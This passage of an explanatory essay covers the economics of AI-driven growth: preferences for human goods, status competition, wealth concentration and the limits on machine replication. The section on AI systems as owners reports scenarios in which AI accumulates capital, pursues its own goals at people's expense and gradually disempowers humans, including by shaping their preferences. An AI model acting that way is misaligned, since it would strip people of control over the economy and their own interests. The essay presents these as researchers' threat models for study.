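They think a fraction of 5 to 10 percent and a θ of about 1.4 are realistic, and with those values GDP could rise several thousandfold or more. They argue that relying on this objection in the past would have led to bad forecasts, because gross world product has grown by a similar factor since the Industrial Revolution. They conclude that a preference for human-made goods is "very unlikely" to block explosive growth, and add that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if GDP didn't.

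But the figures in the table are one-time gains. A 3,200-fold rise allows 30 percent growth for about 31 years, and an eightfold rise allows it for about eight. After that, GDP could grow only as fast as the number of people or the quality of what they do for each other.

The value of f is also a judgment. Imas counts nearly 50 million American jobs, about 30 percent of the labor force, in education, care, hospitality and similar services. If buyers insisted on a human for all of them, the bottom row of the table would be closer to the truth. Assuming constant curvature is also generous, since Bessen's estimates for cloth, steel and cars suggest that θ rises steeply as a good becomes plentiful. As θ rises, the factor falls toward 1/f, which is the gain from moving everyone into human-only work. With f at 10 percent, that is still a tenfold rise in GDP, but it could happen only as fast as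 people changed jobs.

Such wants differ from weak links, the tasks that hold back growth while machines still can't do them. Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate the effect of weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. In an earlier draft, they also consider a few tasks that machines never take over. Workers then eventually receive all income, and growth falls to the slow rate at which people improve. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that machines can do everything. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand or become ever more expensive as the economy grows, from "accessory" work, which need do neither. He suggests that the arts and hospitality may be accessory, and that enough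 computing power could make up for a missing human touch, for example with an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. Better technology removes the bottleneck in Jones and Tonetti's model, but it wouldn't help if patients refused the AI therapist however good it was.

### Rank

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as the need for food, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which people feel only when meeting those needs would put them above others. He thought the world could satisfy its absolute needs fairly soon, but that relative needs might be insatiable, because it takes more to stand out as the general standard of living rises.

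The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea of positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He used the term for goods that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that get worse as more people use them. There can be only so many senior jobs, and a quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford the trip. Any one person can gain by getting ahead, but not everyone can do so at once, which Hirsch compared to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

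A small example shows how such a contest can absorb income. Suppose each person's utility is

−1/(ordinary consumption) + 0.1 × (own status spending ÷ average status spending).

In this example, everyone has the same income. At an income of 1.1, each person spends 1 on ordinary consumption and 0.1 on status, or 9 percent of the budget. At an income of 1,100, each spends 100 on ordinary consumption and 1,000 on status, or 91 percent. Status spending has risen ten-thousandfold, but everyone still spends the average and so still gets a benefit of 0.1 from it. Anyone who cut back alone would fall behind the others.

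The effect on GDP depends on what people buy to gain rank. If they compete by buying machine-made yachts, GDP rises a thousandfold along with income, although most of the growth makes nobody better off. If they compete for a fixed number of beachfront houses, their bids only raise the rents, and GDP rises about tenfold even though machines make a thousand times as much of everything else. Either kind of competition can leave people no better off on average.

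Trammell gives examples of contests in which machines can supply the effort, such as wars, lawsuits, hacking and marketing. He argues that if people care about their share of the total effort, the most natural assumption is that these contests take a constant share of spending as they grow. The share spent on lawyers might shrink if extra legal work eventually stopped affecting verdicts, and the share spent on military equipment might grow if the larger force nearly always won. Rich people can also compete by owning the most impressive productive assets, such as rocket companies, which adds to investment.

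Some people want exclusive things even when they have no one to impress. Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off. Imas thinks this kind of want is hard to satiate. In an interview for Empiricrafting's *Alex Imas*, he imagines a company selling a video-game item that only one player can own. The item would require no human labor, but copying it would destroy its value, so spending on it would hold growth down just as spending on a beach would.

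### Whether people accept substitutes

Fixed-supply goods can take over spending only if people keep preferring them to the other things they could buy with the same money, no matter how much that money can buy. In the first example, someone who gives up a day at the beach in year 17 can get over 7,000 times as many machine-made goods in exchange as they could at the start. If some of those goods are an acceptable substitute, people will switch to them and the price of beach days will stop rising.

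In the Forethought essay, Trammell uses Coca-Cola to show how this usually happens. The company can limit the supply of its original drink as it likes, yet the drink's share of American soda sales has fallen from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent. Other firms drew customers away by inventing many rival sodas rather than by flooding the market with one. Suppose the supply of Coke never grew again but its share of GDP stayed above some minimum. Eventually, it would have to be impossible to make an ounce of another drink that anyone preferred to an ounce of Coke, even with an astronomical amount of matter and energy.

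He makes the same argument about singers. The share of income spent on them is still close to zero today, mostly because people invented other things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who didn't foresee those inventions could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend nearly all their income on songs.

Human goods also take up the buyer's time. As machine-made entertainment improves, going to a concert means giving up a better and better alternative, and at some point even a free ticket isn't worth using. People already spend far more in total on films than on live theater.

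Imas replies that performers are too narrow a comparison, because the relational sector also includes care and education. He argues that cheap factory goods replaced craft work when most households were too poor to pay for the human element, so the decline of artisans is weak evidence about richer societies. He suggests looking at billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and meals cooked for them. Trammell answered in the comments that billionaires' budgets show only how people spend a lot of money on today's goods. He argued that the spending of someone with 40 times the average income in medieval England would have been a poor guide to how an American with $40,000 spends it now. Both cite the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households buy more labor-intensive goods, but that labor's share of income has fallen anyway because new technology kept creating uses for capital.

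Trammell is more convincing about performers, since people have had many centuries to shift their spending toward them and haven't. The history is less informative about nurses and teachers. No machine could do their jobs until recently, so buyers couldn't show whether they wanted a person or only the service.

Rising prices might make some fixed-supply goods more attractive. *Human-Provenance Verification* distinguishes a premium for human work from a Veblen effect, in which a high price itself increases demand because it signals status or authenticity. Buyers drawn by the high price wouldn't look for a cheaper substitute as the price gap widened. The paper offers this as a prediction about markets full of AI products, and the evidence so far doesn't confirm it.

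### A one-in-three chance

Trammell thinks a lasting bottleneck is possible. People pay more in total to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play it better, and he can imagine that they would still prefer their favorite human stars to any entertainment a quintillion-dollar effort could produce. He puts the chance that a fixed-supply good will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen more than tenfold at about one in three. If machines can instead make everything that matters, or good substitutes for it, he sees a one-in-four chance that growth will still be slow. Together, these estimates give even odds that growth never rises more than tenfold.

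Trammell's estimate is hard to compare with Erdil and Besiroglu's "very unlikely" because his also includes natural resources for production and aspects of governance, while theirs covers only the preference for human-made goods. The chance that human wants alone cause the bottleneck must be lower than one in three, but Trammell doesn't say how much lower.

Governments could remove most of these bottlenecks by banning human labor and the rental of beaches and artifacts, which would force people to spend their money on machine-made goods. In the first example, once fixed-supply goods take 90 percent of spending, such a ban would cause an initial loss and then raise GDP growth from 3 to 30 percent a year. It would also take away the things people had chosen to spend that 90 percent on. Trammell calls the ban undesirable for the same reason that banning string quartets would be a mistake.

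## Whose wants the economy would serve

People's wants affect measured growth only as far as they can pay for them. GDP weights each good by its share of spending, so it also weights each buyer by that buyer's share:

g = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … ,

where w₁ is the first buyer's share of all spending, including spending on machines, and h₁ is the average growth in the quantities that buyer buys. Imagine a town of 1,000 people in which one owner does half of all the spending and buys 20 percent more each year. If the other 999 people buy the same things every year, the town's GDP grows by 10 percent. An average that counted every person equally would show growth of 0.02 percent.

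Today wages give most adults some weight in this formula, because roughly 60 percent of income goes to workers. If machines did all the work and people didn't insist on human-made goods, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. Each person's weight would then depend on what they owned and what others gave them.

Ownership is much more concentrated than income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel compare the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for stocks. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded stock, and the poorest half own 1 percent. If stocks were the only source of income, the average household in the top 1 percent would count 2,700 times as much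 in GDP as the average household in the bottom half. Poorer people hold much of their wealth in inexpensive homes, which are of little use for making robots.

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because machines still needed workers, so returns fell and wages rose whenever rich people accumulated capital. They cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the American economy. Full automation would remove this correction, so they expect wealth to concentrate as Piketty described.

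### A saver with 1 percent

Suppose capital in a fully automated economy earns 30 percent a year after wear and tear, no matter how much capital there is. People who consume all their returns start with 99 percent of the capital, and a saver who reinvests everything starts with the other 1 percent. The consumers' capital stays the same while the saver's grows by 30 percent a year, so total output grows at 30 percent times the saver's current share of capital. The table uses continuous compounding.

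| Year | Saver's share of capital | Growth of output | Output, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 10 | 17% | 5% | 1.2 |
| 15 | 48% | 14% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 80% | 24% | 5 |
| 23 | 91% | 27% | 11 |
| 30 | 99% | 30% | 82 |

The saver owns half of all capital after about 15 years and 90 percent after about 23. Growth averages less than 2 percent a year over the first decade, so the economy looks much like today's. A survey at that point would correctly find that almost nobody wanted to build more machines, but it would be a poor guide to how the economy would develop.

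The consumers consume as much in year 30 as at the start, so they lose nothing in absolute terms. Because the saver consumes nothing, total consumption is also unchanged, even though output has risen 82-fold. All the additional output consists of machines that make more machines.

Smaller differences between owners have the same effect more slowly. If the saver's capital outgrew everyone else's by 10 percentage points a year instead of 30, it would take 46 years to reach half of the total. With a gap of 2 points, it would take 230 years. Such a gap could come from higher returns as well as more saving. Trammell and Patel note that private companies, which most people can't invest in, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. In a later conversation with Patel, Trammell said ordinary investors could still buy most of the market, and guessed that access would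 widen in the long run.

The gap could also come from the shape of people's utility. In the earlier example of the saving rule, an owner with a θ of 1 chose growth of 29 percent a year, and an owner with a θ of 2 chose 14.5 percent. If they start with equal fortunes, the first owns almost 99 percent of their combined capital after 30 years. Capital becomes concentrated among the owners whose marginal utility falls most slowly, so the average person's θ is a poor guide to long-run growth. Bounded utility would limit growth only if practically everyone with capital lost interest in having more, or if most did and something kept the exceptions from getting rich.

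Ownership also affects how much fixed-supply goods can slow growth. Trammell told Patel that if one person loses interest in machine-made goods and another never does, the second should save more and end up with most of the wealth. Total spending would then resemble that person's, with almost nothing going to human services.

Imas objected that the return on capital should fall once people have had enough of what machines make, so rich people would save less and consume more. Trammell agreed that the number of robots is a poor guide to the return. One robot might become 100 within a year, but if the price of robots falls almost as fast, their owner can buy hardly any more ballet tickets. That would discourage someone who was saving up for the ballet, but not someone who wanted the robots themselves, whose purchases would help keep the price of robots up.

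### Ramsey's two classes

Economists have studied this kind of divergence since 1928, when Ramsey ended a paper by predicting a society divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger, 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*). Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this prediction for households that earn wages and cannot borrow. In his model's only steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

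Suppose one household has an impatience of 2 percent and the others have 4 percent. Production still needs workers, so the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. While the return is above 4 percent, every household has a reason to save. Below 4 percent, the less patient households prefer to consume their capital, but the patient one keeps accumulating until the return falls to 2 percent.

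Becker's proof left open whether an economy would ever reach this state. Mitra and Sorger show that it does if households can adjust their saving continuously. From some date on, the most patient household owns everything, whatever the initial distribution. If households instead choose their saving once per period, wealth can move in cycles or chaotically, and the most patient household can repeatedly run out of capital. Both versions assume that households live forever, foresee all future prices and pay no taxes. Bouché and Pakhnin find in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people can also keep some capital if new households, which start with nothing, keep joining the economy.

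Full automation would change the result, because the return on capital would no longer fall as capital accumulated. According to Hayashi, a constant interest rate divides households into those whose wealth grows without limit and those whose wealth shrinks toward zero. At a return of 30 percent, nearly everyone who owns capital would be in the first group, since few people are so impatient that they value next year's utility 30 percent less than this year's. Most owners would get richer even as their share of total wealth approached zero. Growth would continue at the pace the fastest accumulators chose, whereas in Becker's model it ends. But people who lost their capital would be worse off than in his model, because they would have no wages to live on or save.

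Trammell and Patel add that attitudes to risk would matter as much as patience. An owner who stakes everything on each promising venture eventually goes broke, and one who takes no risks falls behind. Over a very long time, nearly everything would belong to people who invest to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy called the Kelly rule.

### What could stop the concentration

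Patient people have existed for a long time without coming to own the world. One reason is that they die, and their heirs or foundations spend the money. Ramsey excluded this by assuming that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings and that no disaster would destroy them.

High returns would help fortunes survive wasteful heirs. A fortune that compounds at 7 percent for 25 years grows almost sixfold, so an heir who wastes nine-tenths of it leaves less than the founder started with. At 30 percent it grows about 1,800-fold, and after the same waste it is still about 180 times its original size. Trammell and Patel also expect owners to use trusts more often to prevent heirs from spending quickly. If medicine lets owners live indefinitely, they may never have heirs.

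Taxes could do more. If a tax took half of the saver's returns, the saver would own half of all capital in year 31 instead of year 15. If the government paid the money to people who consumed it, long-run growth would fall from 30 to 15 percent. But if it put the money into a public fund that reinvested everything, growth would be the same as without the tax, and within five years the fund would be larger than the saver's fortune. This assumes the saver keeps reinvesting what is left after tax. Redistribution therefore slows growth if it discourages saving or moves capital to people who save less.

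Trammell and Patel expect a heavy, progressive tax on capital to discourage saving, but think it would still be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than a capital tax would, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving, but capital would still end up in very few hands.

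Any of these taxes on capital would be hard for one country to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and responds to a tax increase in one by putting all new investment in the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about eight years. At 30 percent, this would take about a year and a half. Robot factories also don't need a local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax would need much stronger international coordination than exists today.

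Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, picks out two claims: that workers' share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first is open to doubt. If people kept insisting on human nurses and teachers, much of what capital owners spend would go to wages. But this would happen only if the owners wanted those services, and an owner who wants only more machines would not buy them.

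Redistribution also requires a government able and willing to carry it out. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small group with a huge AI workforce could seize control of existing institutions, or become so rich that those institutions no longer mattered.

### Gifts and public shares

Owners might also give their wealth away. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, who all run companies that develop AI, have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The pledge is not legally binding, and signers can keep accumulating wealth until they die.

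The effect of such gifts on growth depends on what the recipients do with them. If the saver in the example gave half of the fortune to consumers in year 23, growth would drop from 27 to 14 percent, and the saver would again own 91 percent of all capital about eight years later. If the money went to a foundation that reinvested most of its returns, growth would hardly change. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, but with a 30 percent return they could do so and still grow by 25 percent.

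Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, consider whether gifts from rich owners alone could support everyone else. The owners might make an annual donation a condition of doing business with one another, so that each gives because the others would punish a refusal. But a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end the arrangement. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

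Four arrangements can be ranked by how much control over capital they would give people. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and people influence companies only through the politicians they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares on the public's behalf. With universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves. The arrangement that gives people the most control would let each citizen switch off some of the machines, much as workers today can strike.

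The same ranking shows who would decide how much to reinvest. A basic income leaves that choice to existing owners, subject to whatever taxes they pay. A wealth fund gives part of it to the government, and universal basic capital gives it to millions of citizens, who might sell their shares and spend the money unless the law prevented them. Equal ownership could therefore mean slower growth if most citizens were close to satiation, or fast growth if they preferred to keep building.

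Some people fear that governments would stop supporting citizens whose work they no longer needed. Trammell and Ho find this too fatalistic, because rich countries already make large payments to old and disabled people. But those payments depend on voters and taxpayers who mostly still work, so the payments are limited evidence about a country where nobody does.

### If the people with money have enough

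Concentrated ownership could cause the fall in output that Imas considers, because the owners would have all they want and the workers would have no money. He illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so total demand is 200 units a day. The machines could produce 10,000, but their owners leave most of them idle.

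He then works through a larger example. Output equals the amount people would buy regardless of income, divided by the fraction of each extra dollar that they don't spend. At first, workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar and leave 38 cents unspent. If they would buy 38 regardless of income, output is 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100.

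AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which raises the unspent part of each dollar to 76.5 cents. Lower prices raise baseline purchases only to 40 because people are nearly satiated, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52. If lower prices had raised baseline purchases to 80, output would have stayed at 100 or above even if wages had disappeared.

This example leaves out investment. When Imas includes it, owners would have to invest more than half of output to prevent a decline, up from 15 percent before. He considers that unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. But full automation would create those opportunities. In the economy with a million robots, owners who reinvest half of output get 40 percent growth.

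For output to fall, owners must reach a hard limit on what they want to consume, and AI must not bring new goods that they want. Owners must also leave their savings idle, which could happen if interest rates can't fall far enough to make investment attractive. And governments and central banks must fail to respond. Imas himself says AI will "probably not" cause negative growth. Trammell told him the conditions were implausible, and Imas replied that this was the point of his essay. Patel finds it especially hard to imagine a world in which AI can do everything and nobody wants to build another data center.

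Even if demand did collapse, the result would be a slump, in which the economy produces less than it could. Output could recover quickly if the government gave people money to spend, for example through dividends from a public fund. A long slump could do lasting damage, since owners wouldn't replace machines that wore out, but any owner who still wanted more could buy idle machines cheaply. A limit on long-run growth, by contrast, would persist even with every machine in use, because the owners would rather consume than build.

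### If the people with money don't save

*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes a decline caused by too little saving. Each generation works when young, saves part of its wages and consumes the savings when old. Machines and software make one kind of good, called "corn" in the model, and people provide services such as therapy, called "prayers". When software starts to last longer, programmers benefit at first because their work stays useful. But as old code piles up, companies need less new code, and programmers move into services, where they push down wages. Young people with lower wages save less, so the next generation has fewer machines.

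In one simulation that Imas reports, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level. The capital stock falls by 65 percent and wages by 25 percent. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) likewise finds that better robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when saving is low. It also finds that in some cases a small improvement in robots is harmful even though a large one would be beneficial.

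The two kinds of decline have opposite symptoms. In a demand collapse, owners save too much and interest rates get stuck near zero. In Benzell's model, people save too little, so capital is scarce and earns very high returns. Giving money to people who are likely to spend it would help in a demand collapse but could make the decline in Benzell's model worse.

High returns could also reverse the decline that Benzell describes. In the Empiricrafting interview, he concedes that a single patient group, such as the Harvard endowment or the Catholic Church, would eventually grow rich enough to end the shortage of capital. The two-owner example works the same way. The decline could still last for generations, since each period in the model represents 30 to 40 years. But it would limit growth permanently only if nobody was patient or if governments kept taking patient people's wealth.

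### When AI systems or states are the owners

The most patient owner could be a company or an AI system. In his conversation with Trammell and Imas, Patel argued that companies and AI systems that grow will become more common than those that don't, whatever their designers intended. An AI system that controlled 1 percent of all capital and reinvested everything would follow the same path as the saver in the table.

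Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that growth can explode only if AI takes over high-level decisions. They count management, politics and military command among the tasks that production needs, so slow human decisions would hold back the rest of production. They put growth at 1.75 percent a year if people keep making these decisions and at perhaps 20 to 30 percent if AI makes them. People might hand over control willingly, because companies that kept human managers would lose customers to those that didn't.

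This argument conflates setting goals with carrying them out. The saver can decide once to reinvest everything and leave the rest to machines, just as shareholders today own companies without approving every purchase. Human owners could therefore have rapid growth without making every decision themselves. But after delegating so much, they might no longer be able to tell whether the machines were still pursuing the goals they had set.

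Growiec and Prettner's first disaster scenario shows that the growth rate would reveal little about whose wants the economy serves. In an economy that serves people, the yearly change in capital, K, is Y − C − δK, where Y is output, C is human consumption and δK is wear and tear. In the disaster, an AI maximizes its utility from some other good, C†, that does nothing for people; their examples are paperclips and an endless novel written by a language model. The change in capital becomes Y − C† − δK. If the AI is as patient as a human owner and its utility has the same curvature, the economy grows at the same rate.

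In another scenario, the AI provides most of what people want but leaves out something they need to survive, such as fresh water or oxygen. Even an AI that tried to serve everyone would have to weigh people's interests against each other. Maximizing total utility might favor an enormous population, while maximizing average utility might favor a small one. Maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person would mean sharing everything equally.

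Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that people would accept in exchange for 20 percent annual growth. With impatience of 1 percent, it is 59 percent if θ is 1 and less than one in 100,000 if θ is 2. The second figure is far below the few percent in Jones's calculations, largely because the models set utility to zero at different levels of consumption. Growiec and Prettner's numbers imply that people already consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value, so their utility is almost at its ceiling. In Jones's version with a θ of 2, they consume seven times that amount. Both models imply that people with bounded utility would be much more reluctant to hand over control, but the exact risk they would accept is unknown.

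People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI could displace them step by step from the economy, government and culture. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, one of the paper's contributors argued that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, which AI systems will understand better than human investors do, so the human share of capital could fall to roughly zero. If AI-controlled capital grew 10 percentage points faster than human capital, it would go from 1 percent of the total to half in 46 years, without theft or violence.

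Governments might not prevent this. According to the comment, states depend on their citizens today because people staff the offices and security forces, can revolt, and vote, but this dependence will probably weaken at about the same time as the economy's need for workers. Trammell and Patel had suggested that people might keep some power through their ability to cause destruction, for example with biological weapons. The comment argues that such weapons threaten humans far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that they would give the state a reason to want fewer humans.

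A state that owned most of the capital might also want growth more than its citizens did. Trammell and Patel point out that the country with the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten it militarily. A government that feared this would have a reason to keep reinvesting even if all its citizens were satiated.

The comment's last objection is that economists treat preferences as given, although culture shapes them. If AI systems produced most of the culture, people could keep legal ownership of everything and still come to want what suited those systems. High growth would then satisfy the owners' wants, but it would be hard to say whose wants they were originally.

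It isn't clear how statisticians would count an AI's wants. They treat the electricity that a company's computers use as an input, which doesn't add to GDP separately. If they recognized the AI as a person with its own income, the same electricity would be consumption. An economy might make 100 units of goods for people and use 900 units of electricity for an AI's private projects. If the electricity grew by 30 percent in one year while the goods stayed constant, GDP would grow by 27 percent with the AI counted as a consumer. It wouldn't grow at all if the electricity were only an input and nobody bought the results.

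Either figure could mislead people about their own prospects. If AI systems did 99 percent of the spending and their purchases grew by 30 percent a year, the loss of everything people consume would lower GDP by 1 percent, and GDP would recover in about two weeks.

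## What unbounded goals would do to growth, and for how long

Growth can continue after most people have all they want if a few owners have an unbounded goal, such as ever more computation, settled planets or new minds. An extra unit of these would keep much of its value as the quantity grew, whereas an extra coat or car would become nearly worthless. The owners would then shift their spending toward the unbounded goal, and growth in that one good would eventually determine GDP growth.

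How much unbounded goals would raise growth, and for how long, depends on the curvature of people's utility functions. Suppose people spend half their money on fixed-supply goods and half on computation, and the quantity of computation grows by 30 percent a year. GDP initially grows by 15 percent a year. The table shows how growth changes after that, with continuous compounding.

| Curvature (θ) of the utility from computation | GDP growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
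|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 25% | 29% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Computation takes over the budget only if θ is below 1. If θ is exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, but half of all spending still goes to the fixed-supply goods and GDP growth never rises above 15 percent. If the utility from computation is the logarithm of the logarithm of its quantity, utility still has no ceiling, but computation's share of spending shrinks and GDP growth slowly approaches zero. So the claim holds in full only for goals for which the marginal utility of computation falls more slowly than its quantity rises. Owners with such goals also have the most reason to save, so they could start with 1 percent of all capital, like the saver in the earlier example, and still end up with nearly all of it.

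### Planets, computers and minds

Space settlement can easily be a goal of this kind. Someone who wants as many settled planets as possible may care as much about the thousandth as about the first, in which case θ is zero. Trammell told Patel that some people in the past might have liked to live forever and fill the universe with monuments to themselves. He called this "a weird preference" but said that people really do have it.

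The evidence on computation is more mixed. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel cites a finding by Jones that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, which suggests a θ above 1. Trammell offers a pessimistic reading of Moore's law, the long decline in the cost of computing: people run out of uses so fast that the value of a unit of computation halves every 18 months. AI may have changed this, since Patel says that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than three years ago, even though better chips have come out. New uses can evidently raise the value of computation again, much as new goods raise the ceiling on utility, but three years of rental prices are too short a record to tell whether they will keep doing so.

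An owner might also want to create minds. Trammell says this is one reason a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, might never have enough wealth. He traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that the energy of the stars could power an enormous number of happy simulated lives.

This goal can be unbounded even if no single mind's utility is. Suppose a mind that consumes x units has a utility of 1 − 1/x, so none can ever exceed 1. If an owner divides C units equally among N minds, their total utility follows the same formula as Trammell's model with N goods:

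N × (1 − N/C).

But this owner can choose N. The total is highest when N is half of C, so each mind gets 2 units. With 1,000 units, the owner creates 500 minds and the total is 250. With 2,000 units, the owner creates 1,000 minds and the total is 500, whereas a single mind with all 2,000 units would have a utility of 0.9995. The total is always a quarter of the resources, so its θ is zero. Bounded human utility therefore doesn't limit growth when the number of consumers can grow as fast as output, provided the owners care about adding more of them.

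Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy in which the number of consumers grows even if nobody values new minds for their own sake. It is populated by emulations, which are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to behave as those people would. Companies copy the best emulated workers like software until wages fall to about the cost of running another copy. Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month or so. The emulations never get rich enough to be satiated, because each new copy starts with little. If their number grows by 30 percent a year and each one keeps buying the same things, GDP also grows by 30 percent, as long as statisticians count them as people.

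Trammell describes world GDP growth before birth rates fell as mostly population growth, with each person having about the same food, clothing and shelter. Rising living standards and new goods became the main source of growth only afterward. Emulations would bring back the older pattern, with the population growing as fast as computers could be manufactured. But if simpler AI systems could do the same work more cheaply, companies would have no reason to copy people, and the population of minds would grow only if some owner wanted it to.

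### Do today's owners have such goals?

SpaceX has stated such a goal in its application to launch AI data centers into orbit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) report in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* that one of the main motives the company gives is the transition toward a Kardashev Type II civilization, which would use the entire energy output of its star. (Smith works for Blue Origin, a competitor of SpaceX.) Companies write such applications to persuade a regulator, so this one shows that the goal is respectable enough to state, but not how much profit SpaceX's owners would give up for it.

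Patel cites how the richest people use their money as evidence of unbounded goals. Elon Musk talks about building mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers) on the Moon. Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share, but he prefers to let the company build more data centers. This behavior is weaker evidence than it looks, because many owners with bounded utility would also save heavily under the saving rule.

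Imas doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. In his view, rich industrialists mostly accumulated it to win admiration and eventually spent it on things they wanted or on building libraries. Patel replied that they spent it because they were going to die. Imas conceded that his argument doesn't rule out a few exceptions, who might be enough to sustain growth if wealth became very concentrated. Trammell added that people can want unlimited wealth for other ends, such as political, philosophical or religious influence. Each side in a contest over what society believes has a reason to outspend the others, however much they already spend.

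Readers raised the same argument about competition in the comments on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, an earlier and more technical version of Binder's growth estimates. One reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy doubled every month. Another compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where expansion doesn't depend on whether the native animals want the products. A further reply was that there is no limit to what an arms race or a project to remake the world to fit an ideology can cost. The first reader accepted that all this was possible but didn't see it as the normal extension of today's economy.

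An arms race can keep growth going even if no one has an unbounded goal, because a government that fears being outgrown will keep reinvesting. Binder calculates that if industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start can produce four times as much as its rival. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for this reason. The race would end if the countries could agree to stop and verify that they had, but an owner who wanted to settle the galaxy would gain nothing from such an agreement. Binder thinks a ban on automated industry would be very hard to maintain, since any country that broke it would soon be far richer than the rest.

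### How fast machines could copy themselves

In the sA argument, growth depends on how many robots a robot can build in a year. Trammell uses octopuses to set a lower bound on the maximum rate that is physically possible. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 20 days. He thinks the true maximum is probably much higher, because octopuses did not evolve to maximize this number. An octopus egg also has to build a whole octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work among many specialized factories.

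But octopuses don't need steel or electricity, so a better guide for an industrial economy is the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. Today's large solar farms take about a year, so an economy that ran on them couldn't double in much less than a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates how far better engineering could shorten the payback. Most of a solar panel's mass helps it survive decades outdoors, which is unnecessary if the power supply doubles every few weeks. Panels designed to last one year, with storage and transmission lines 1,000 kilometers long, could pay back their energy in about ten days. After allowing for the energy needed to build the panel factories and the time needed to move materials between them, the paper estimates that the power supply could double in between ten days and a month.

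This is close to the octopus figure, but it covers only energy. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains, and the analysis leaves open whether they could multiply as quickly. The same project finds that an economy powered by solar panels would take almost a year and a half to double with today's production methods.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named for the period in which robots build more robots at an accelerating pace. The paper identifies natural resources as a possible bottleneck. By Trammell's summary, it argues that superintelligent machines trying to multiply as fast as possible would probably reach something like the octopus rate before resources ran short.

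According to *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, building enough capital for an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the world's oil, so further growth would need other fuels. Other minerals set looser limits. The fast-growing solar design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium at about five times humanity's present energy use, though seawater contains far more iodine and other designs could do without cesium. Tin would run short at about 50 times present energy use. Covering all the land on Earth with solar panels would supply roughly 300 times present energy use.

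So a very fast explosion would soon run out of land. A 300-fold increase takes a little over eight doublings, which would be about eight months if the power supply doubled every month and about eight years if it doubled every year.

### From the Earth to the Sun

Humanity uses 633 exajoules of energy a year, which is about 2×10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts, about 19 trillion times as much. Energy use would have to double only about 44 times to reach the Sun's entire output.

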